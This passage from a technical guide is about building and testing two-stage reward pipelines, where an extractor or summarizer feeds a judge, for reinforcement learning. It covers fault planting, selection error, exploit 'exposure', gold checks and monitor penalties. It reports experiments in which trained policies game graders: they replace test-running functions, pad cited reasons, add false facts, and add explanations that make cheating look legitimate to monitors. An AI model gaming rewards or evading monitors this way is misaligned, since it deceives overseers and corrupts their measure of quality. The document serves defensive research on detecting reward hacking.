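The reply-only judge is an extreme case of a two-stage pipeline, with the final reply as the handoff. The same reasoning applies to any extractor, selector or summarizer. If the handoff contains no trace of a fault, the judge can't distinguish the faulty run from its original. The pipeline's paired discrimination therefore can't exceed the share of faults that reach the handoff, whichever judge is used. If 40% of faults reach it, the upper limit is 0.40.

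A builder can measure the share of faults that the first stage leaves out without running the judge. The builder takes correct runs, plants one fault in each, and replays the rest of the run if the environment allows it. The first-stage model then processes both versions, and the builder checks whether its output for the faulty version includes the planted fault. A mechanical comparison of the two outputs isn't enough for a summarizer, because its wording can change between calls even when the input is the same.

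The faults should vary in position (early, middle or late), in place (an action, a tool output, a file or a screenshot) and in the length of the run. Three positions and four places make 12 combinations, so the builder needs 600 faulty runs to test 50 faults in each. Within one combination, a measured share of 80% then has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Varying run length as well multiplies the number of runs by the number of lengths tested. Most of the work is creating and checking the runs and passing each one through the first stage once.

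The checking matters because a fault can leave traces where the builder didn't intend. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their notes appeared more than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. If a planted error also triggers a warning ten steps later, the first stage may forward the warning, and the builder may conclude that the first stage reads the earlier step reliably.

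This check covers only the faults and places the builder thought of. A result of 80% for planted test failures is little evidence about unrequested emails. The share can also fall once the policy's flaws start appearing in other places.

### Accounting for every step and file

Without using a model, code can list every step, file and screenshot in the record and mark each one as forwarded, summarized or left out. The builder can use the list to see if the first stage always skips a certain folder, and the judge can use it to request a missing item. At 15 tokens a line, the list for a run of 300 steps adds 4,500 tokens to the handoff.

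An entry can cover a step without mentioning what went wrong there. For example, "Step 41: converted the customer records" covers the step but leaves out its 300 failures. *OmitEHR* (2026) makes a finer check on summaries of hospital records. For each sentence in the source, it estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the content in a summary, and whether the summary states it directly, reflects it indirectly or omits it. An adjustable budget sets how much the system checks. More checking catches more omissions but costs more and gives reviewers more work.

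*OmitEHR* learns what belongs in a summary from summaries that clinicians wrote. Few builders of judging pipelines have a comparable collection. Training such a checker on the first-stage model's own summaries would be a mistake, because the checker would learn to treat whatever that model usually omits as unimportant.

Karkehabadi and colleagues instead test whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source. They tried this on 80 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair covering the fact and the other omitting it. After they adjusted for harmless rewording, the method's AUROC was 0.591 to 0.624. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a random omission above a random non-omission, so guessing gives 0.5. The method is too weak to decide a reward, though it might help a person choose which summaries to inspect.

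### Asking for evidence against success

Fox and colleagues suggest that judges miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives them nothing specific to check. They replace it with many specific questions. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and further checks then determine whether the note contains each fact. On held-out notes, this method ranked the flawed note below its twin in 79% of pairs, compared with 53 to 65% for the best ordinary judge. About a third of the improvement came from the list alone, and the rest came from giving a separate verdict on each fact.

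One call can read the record and list only evidence against success, such as failed commands, unmet requirements and changes that the user didn't request, each with its location. It shouldn't see the handoff, because that might influence what it looks for. A second call checks which items the handoff lacks, and code adds the missing items to what the judge reads.

Averaging the pipeline's verdicts hides a single serious omission among dozens of minor facts that are present. On average, the correct notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and the flawed ones 92.9%. Flagging every note that lacked a fact graded critical caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

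Even the better methods missed most omissions. On the full set, the critical-fact rule caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes, and cost $0.45 per note. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, for less than $0.05 per note. When the note repeated the missing fact under another heading, the rule caught none of the 57 cases and the prompt caught 4.

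On 261 real notes, the false alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. These are upper bounds, because a review panel may have missed some real omissions in the notes it cleared. In training, rejecting runs on such a signal could deny many good runs their reward, so the builder should use the check to give the judge facts to consider instead of letting it reject a run by itself.

The method also doesn't replace an ordinary check for false statements. Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of facts they covered. When the error was something added or altered, the system ranked 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% for the best ordinary design. The studies above used documents rather than agents' runs. On a long run, the model that looks for unfavorable evidence may miss the same parts of it as the summarizer, especially if they are the same model.

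### Sending random raw excerpts

With random sampling, code picks a few steps or passages after the run ends and sends them unaltered to the judge or a person. The selection doesn't depend on any model's judgment of relevance, and the policy can't arrange its work around the selection because nobody knows it in advance.

In a random sample of 10 steps from a 300-step run, a flaw visible in only one step turns up about 3% of the time, and a flaw visible in 30 steps turns up about 66% of the time. A small sample is therefore poor protection for a single run, but it works much better as an audit across many. In 1,000 runs that each hide a one-step flaw, the samples would contain about 33 of the flaws, enough to show the builder that the first stage has a gap and where to look for it.

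At 500 tokens per step, the judge reads 5,000 more tokens per run. A person who needs five minutes per sample would spend more than 80 hours on 1,000 runs, so human review is practical only for a small share. Drawing more of the samples from items that the coverage list marks as left out makes better use of the effort.

Raw excerpts also bring back the text the first stage was meant to keep out, including the policy's claims about its work and any injected text. A separate judge can read the excerpts and report only whether it found a problem and at which step. An excerpt may also look harmless without its context. For example, a refund looks normal if the sample doesn't show that no eligibility check took place.

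### Facts that never entered the record

None of these checks can find events that were never recorded. Planted faults can reveal that a type of failure leaves no trace, but not which real runs contain it. A coverage list can be complete and every sampled excerpt accurate even if the log omits the 300 failed conversions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore argues that a judge must be able to query the environment when the text it receives can't settle the question.

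A builder can also make it harder for the policy to keep facts out of the record. The software that runs the agent's tools can log every command and its full error output somewhere the agent can't write. This doesn't help if a command produces no error message, for example because the agent turned messages off, so some checks have to examine the result itself.

But more evidence won't necessarily improve the judge. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a judge with checks written in code. The code had identified 27 safety violations in runs by five models, and a judge that read the transcript missed 12 of them. When the judge also received the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The benchmark therefore uses code for every criterion that its developers can write as a rule. In the migration example, a coded check would count the customer records in the new database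 and find 49,700 instead of 50,000, even if the agent had recorded no errors.

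## Testing the whole pipeline before and during training

A first stage can do well on planted faults and still belong to a pipeline that rewards the wrong outputs. The judge may misread a correct handoff, or training may lead the policy to outputs that nobody thought to test. The builder therefore has to test both stages together and keep testing as the policy changes. The procedure has six steps:

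1. Build a labeled set of outputs that includes abnormal ones.
2. Measure each stage and the whole pipeline on that set.
3. Sample the starting policy to see which flaws it already produces.
4. Train with a gold check running alongside.
5. If the reward and the gold check diverge, replace one stage at a time to find the fault.
6. Patch the fault and test again.

Several studies support individual steps, but none of them carried out the whole procedure on a two-stage pipeline.

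### Building the labeled set

Each entry needs an output, a label for its true quality, and the handoff that a perfect first stage would produce from that output. A person usually has to write or correct the handoff, which keeps the set small, but without it the builder can't tell which stage made a mistake. The set also needs abnormal outputs, because in the audit by Yu and colleagues, restricting inputs helped only on abnormal responses. Planting faults can supply bad runs with known flaws.

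Arunkumar and colleagues built an unusually precise set of explanations for their task of explaining access-control decisions. They used templates to write six types for each of 60 requests. One type gave exactly the right reasons, one gave half of them, and one cited every possible reason. The other three gave no reasons, the wrong decision, or only irrelevant reasons. The type that cited every possible reason mattered most, because it shows before training whether a score will reward padding.

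A test set for a claim extractor could include answers full of true but irrelevant facts. A test set for a selector could include runs whose only mistake comes early, and one for a summarizer could include runs in which the agent never confirmed its work.

The entries should include pairs of better and worse outputs for the same prompt, since GRPO compares such outputs. Other pairs should have the same flaw in different places, such as in a sentence in one output and in a table or log file in the other. The builder should also set some entries aside while improving the pipeline.

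### Measuring rankings with selection error

Selection error is the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two outputs. A tie counts as half an error:

selection error = P(worse output scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A grader that chooses at random gets 0.5. This measure suits training better than the average size of a grader's mistakes, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change the updates.

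The builder measures the judge's own selection error by giving it the correct handoffs from the labeled set, then measures the pipeline's selection error by running both stages on the original outputs. The difference between the two is the error that the first stage adds.

In the earlier invented example, the first stage passes 80% of the flaws to the judge, which catches 95% of those it receives. Suppose each flawed output has a flawless twin that the pipeline always accepts. With correct handoffs, the judge misses 5% of the flaws. Each miss produces a tie, which counts as half an error, so the judge's selection error is 0.025. In the whole pipeline, 24% of the pairs end in a tie, so the selection error is 0.12, of which the first stage adds 0.095.

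The builder should report ties and reversals separately, because a reversal teaches the policy to prefer the worse output, while a tie teaches it nothing about the difference between the two. When the first stage omits a flaw, the result is a tie if the two outputs are otherwise identical. It may be a reversal if the flaw also brought a visible benefit, for example if a coding agent got a feature working by deleting a safety check.

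### Corrupting one part of the score at a time

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether selection error predicts what happens in training. They started with a score that a program can compute exactly, corrupted one part of it at a time, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each version. They also computed the exact score during training, but it did not affect the reward.

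The table gives each version's selection error and how far it overestimated (+) or underestimated (−) the true score on the test explanations. The last column shows the policy's true score after training, up or down from 0.731 at the start. Two figures in that column come from separate runs.

| What the training score gets wrong | Selection error | Average gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
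| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model as extractor | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Random extraction errors, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random extraction errors, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random extraction errors, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
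| Checks only that needed reasons are present | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the reasons suffice | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

In an earlier audit on a single set of access rules, the selection error was 0.208 for the score that checks whether the reasons are sufficient and 0.504 for the score that checks only the decision.

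The two scores that check only for needed or sufficient reasons do not penalize extra ones, and both led to padding, including in the run whose training score reached 0.940. Response length would not have revealed the padding, because responses cited more reasons while their word count stayed within the usual range.

The score that checks only the decision failed differently. Almost every answer gave the right decision, so all eight answers in a group usually got full marks. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. A first stage could cause the same problem by reducing every run to a label such as "completed".

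The language model extractor shows why rankings matter more than averages. At the start of training, it gave the policy's answers an average score of 0.884, when their true score was 0.731. Its selection error was low, however, and the hack that the researchers had informally expected never appeared.

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a simple rule to the results. Damage is how far the final true score falls below the average of the runs with the exact score. If s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produce an update, then

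damage ≈ β × s × u

where β is 1.81 for scores that overestimate quality and 0.77 for scores that underestimate it. For the first run with the score that checks whether reasons suffice, s is 0.209 and u is 0.547, so the rule gives 0.207. The actual damage was 0.204.

This close fit did not hold in a second implementation, where the same score caused damage of between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Scores that overestimate quality again did more harm for a given selection error. A builder can therefore use selection error to compare pipelines, but not to predict how much quality a training run will lose.

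### Why random extraction errors are an easy case

Arunkumar and colleagues simulated an unreliable extractor by giving each of ten features a fixed chance of error. An error could drop a reason the policy had cited from the extracted list or add one it had not cited. At a 15% chance per feature, about 80% of responses have at least one extraction error (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

With a 5% error rate, the policy still improved to 0.821. With 15% and 30%, it finished below its starting score. Random errors can therefore dilute the learning signal enough to harm the policy, even though they give it nothing to exploit. The training score underestimated the policy's true quality, so it did not hide the decline. This result depended on stable training. In an earlier setup with no limit on the size of each update, the policy trained with 15% errors collapsed to 0.083 on a small test.

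Real extraction errors often depend on how the text is written, which the policy controls. Suppose an extractor misses 2% of the false claims in ordinary sentences and 34% of those in tables. If a quarter of the false claims in the original outputs are in tables, it misses 10% overall, the same as an extractor that misses 10% at random. If training moves all the false claims into tables, the first extractor misses 34% of them, while the second still misses 10%.

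An experiment with simulated monitors supports this concern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems. The policy could earn full marks by replacing the function that ran the tests, so a monitor penalized outputs it flagged as cheating. Some monitors were real models, while others were simulated by flipping a share of the true labels at random, which gave the policy no pattern of errors to learn. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training.

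The good result for the language model extractor is also limited evidence, because it comes from a single run on a task with ten known features. An extractor for research reports has to find claims that nobody listed in advance, in text that the policy can arrange in many ways. To test for errors that a policy could exploit, the builder can put the same claims in sentences, tables, footnotes and code comments, then compare how often the extractor finds them. Large differences suggest that the policy could influence what gets extracted by choosing where to put a claim, even if the average rate is good.

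### Sampling the starting policy

The labeled set shows which flaws get through the pipeline, but not how often the policy produces them. Exposure combines the two. Lyu and colleagues express it as the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern can expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Suppose each training step contains 256 responses. A pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time is rewarded 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 times per step on average. A second pattern, with rates of 1% and 90%, is rewarded 2.3 times. A test of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, but the 2% pattern is rewarded more often at the start, so the policy is more likely to exploit it first.

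In their experiments, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, it was neither the pattern the policy produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often.

Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, its AUROC was 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false positive rate alone. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard prompts, policies exploited one judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.933, in only one.

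The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems to measure how often the policy produced each pattern. These 4,000 responses are about 5% of what one training run generates. If a pattern never appears among them, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to about 0.19. Agent runs cost much more to sample. After 300 runs without a pattern, its rate could still be 1%, an exposure of 2.6 runs in every 256. Policies in the main experiments exploited patterns with exposures as low as 1.92, so 300 clean runs would not rule out a problem.

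Nobody has yet measured exposure for an extractor, selector or summarizer. In a two-stage pipeline, the acceptance rate must be measured by running both stages, because the first stage can block some patterns and help others. Suppose 3% of a policy's responses contain boasts about the work and 2% contain a table with a serious flaw. A judge that reads everything accepts 40% of the boasts and 5% of the flawed tables, giving exposures of 3.1 and 0.3. With an extractor in front, the pipeline accepts 2% of the boasts and 50% of the flawed tables. The exposures become 0.2 and 2.6, so the likely exploit is now the flawed table instead of the boast.

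The builder should do this sampling on hard prompts, where all the exploitation in this study occurred. On problems the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy problems.

These results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with integer answers. Lyu and colleagues also seeded the patterns beforehand by adding them to the fine-tuning examples, where they made up about a quarter of the total in the main runs. Six further runs used only two patterns, seeded in 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again identified the first exploit every time. But seeding does not show how a policy comes to produce a flaw on its own, and a larger policy may find patterns that aren't on the builder's list.

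Exposure also didn't predict later takeovers. In one of the six further runs, a pattern with an exposure of 3.4 was exploited at step 50. A second pattern, with an exposure of 0.9, was exploited at step 70 and had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

Early in training, the judge accepts few answers in each group, so a pattern accepted 61% of the time does much better than average. Once that pattern fills most of the group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, and only patterns accepted more often can still beat it. The builder therefore has to sample the policy again during training and track rare patterns with high acceptance rates.

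### Training with a gold check alongside

During training, the builder runs the gold check on the same outputs as the pipeline or on a regular test set. The gold check must read the original output, because an incomplete handoff would mislead it as well.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how to use such a check when no program can compute the right answer. Each policy was trained on medical or science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, the policies answered 300 test questions. The training judge and a panel of three frontier models then graded the answers with the same rubric.

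The exploitation rate looks only at criteria for which the policy has recently started to earn credit. Let N be 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and let w be its weight. Then

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

If 200 criteria of equal weight earn credit for the first time and all three models on the panel reject 130 of them, the rate is 65%. Requiring unanimous rejection makes this a cautious estimate.

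With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The weak judge's early rates were probably high partly because small changes in an answer can flip an unreliable verdict, so the trend is more informative than any single value.

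Quality also declined on an independent medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Someone watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

The panel can be wrong. Its unanimous rejections matched the labels of medical and science experts with an average F1 score of about 80%. Evasion can also carry over between judges. In one experiment by Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34% for three judges the policy had never trained against. A builder should therefore have people check some of the outputs, or check them with code where possible.

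So far, the exploitation rate has been applied only to judges that read the full response. The builder of a two-stage pipeline could calculate it from the final credit, then check the handoff for each answer that was wrongly credited. If the share of these answers with wrong or incomplete handoffs rises during training, the policy is probably exploiting the first stage. Simpler statistics can also give an early warning, such as the number of claims per answer, the share of fields the extractor leaves empty and the types of files the selector skips.

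A single overall score can hide damage even when the check is exact. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padded policy on real access rules, it had the highest overall score of any version. It cited nearly every relevant reason, which outweighed its low precision. A gold check for research reports should therefore track false, missing and irrelevant claims separately.

The rubric study also offers a signal that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unaided. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A builder could use the signal to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which stage is at fault, and nobody has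 tested it on agents' runs.

### Replacing one stage at a time

When the reward keeps rising but the gold check's score doesn't, the builder collects outputs that the pipeline accepts and the gold check rejects. A person should confirm that the gold check is right before the builder grades the same outputs again with one stage replaced.

Suppose there are 200 such outputs. The builder corrects their handoffs and gives them to the original judge, which rejects 130. A stronger judge that reads the original handoffs rejects only 30. Most of the problem therefore lies in the first stage, and a stronger judge alone would help little. With both changes, the pipeline rejects 170. It probably accepts the other 30 because of a gap in the criteria.

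In the rubric study, a policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. Replacing either stage would not fix this disagreement, because the rubric gave most of its weight to what an answer should include and little to errors or padding.

The corrected handoffs should have the same format and about the same length as the originals, or the judge may react to the change in style. The builder should also repeat the test on outputs from early in training. If correcting the handoffs fixes 40% of the early errors and 65% of the late ones, the first stage accounts for a growing share of the errors.

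This test finds the cause of past errors but can't show what the policy would learn from a corrected pipeline. To find that out, the builder needs short training runs from the same checkpoint, each with one stage replaced. Arunkumar and colleagues did something similar by corrupting one part of an exact score in each run. Nobody has tried this with a selector or summarizer for agents' runs.

### Penalizing or dropping suspicious outputs

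Instead of stopping the run, a builder can add a monitor that lowers the reward of outputs it flags as exploitation. Wong and colleagues tested this with judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. They ran each setup ten times. With a simple penalty from either type of monitor, the policy still learned to cheat in most runs on the programming problems.

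The policy partly learned to make its cheating look legitimate. The share of cheating outputs with an explanation after the code was 5% in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with a judge. A summarizer might repeat such an explanation in its handoff, so a monitor that reads only the handoff could be misled too.

A simple calculation shows how good a monitor has to be. Let R be the reward for a correct solution, which a successful cheat also earns, and let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed. The monitor flags a share d of the cheats and a share a of the honest attempts, and each flag costs L. On average, cheating earns R − dL and an honest attempt earns sR − aL. Honest attempts therefore earn more when

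(d − a)L > (1 − s)R

In the programming experiments, R and L were both 3, and s was about 0.35 when cheating took hold. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy has a d of 0.9 and an a of 0.1. The left side is 2.4 and the right side is 1.95, so honest attempts earn more than cheating. If the policy learns to evade a real monitor and d falls to 0.7, the left side drops to 1.8 and cheating earns more again.

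Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating in the experiments, but they also increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. With the strongest penalty, which rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with policies that returned only incorrect answers.

Dropping flagged outputs from training gives the policy less information about the monitor. With probes, this stopped the policy from changing its internal activations to avoid detection, but the policy could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. With judges, dropping flagged outputs did not help.

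More capable judges held up better during training, even though all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. Easier problems also helped. Without a monitor, the policy learned to cheat in every run on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set. This agrees with the results of Lyu and colleagues. However, easier problems may also teach the policy less.

Another experiment in the study by Wong and colleagues graded short biographies with a two-stage pipeline that extracted claims from the first paragraph and checked them against Wikipedia. The reward also counted facts, and the policy learned to add false ones because the extra detail raised the reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. A basic judge used as a monitor did nothing to prevent this. A more capable judge that flagged more outputs, combined with easier subjects, suppressed the behavior completely. The monitors looked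 for invented facts in the biographies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor can protect an extractor from exploitation.

A monitor could protect the first stage directly by comparing each extract or summary with the original record and flagging omissions and misstatements. It should be separate from the gold check, because once a check affects the reward, the policy can learn to evade it, and the builder no longer has an independent measure of quality.

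### Patching and testing again

Blocking one pattern may only lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different one, so the pattern it exploited first did not change. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and another took its place with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

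Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four patched runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern gave little advantage because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all answers. After a patch, the builder should therefore recalculate exposure for the remaining patterns and check which ones the pipeline accepts much more often than an average output.

The builder should resume training from a checkpoint that predates the exploitation, because a policy that already often produces a pattern will probably also produce variants that the patch misses. Lyu and colleagues saw more exploitation when they seeded patterns more heavily. In the runs with the four main judges, there were 112 combinations of run and pattern at each seeding dose, and the policy exploited none at the lowest dose, 2 at the middle dose and 7 at the highest, although this trend fell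 just short of statistical significance.

Before resuming training, the builder adds the new failures to the labeled set and tests both stages on the whole set, because a patch can break cases the pipeline previously handled. For example, an instruction to include every table may fill a summary with routine figures and push out a failed command that it used to mention. If several patches in a row only move the exploitation to another part of the output, the builder should change the handoff between the stages, perhaps by replacing a free-text summary with values that code can check against the record.
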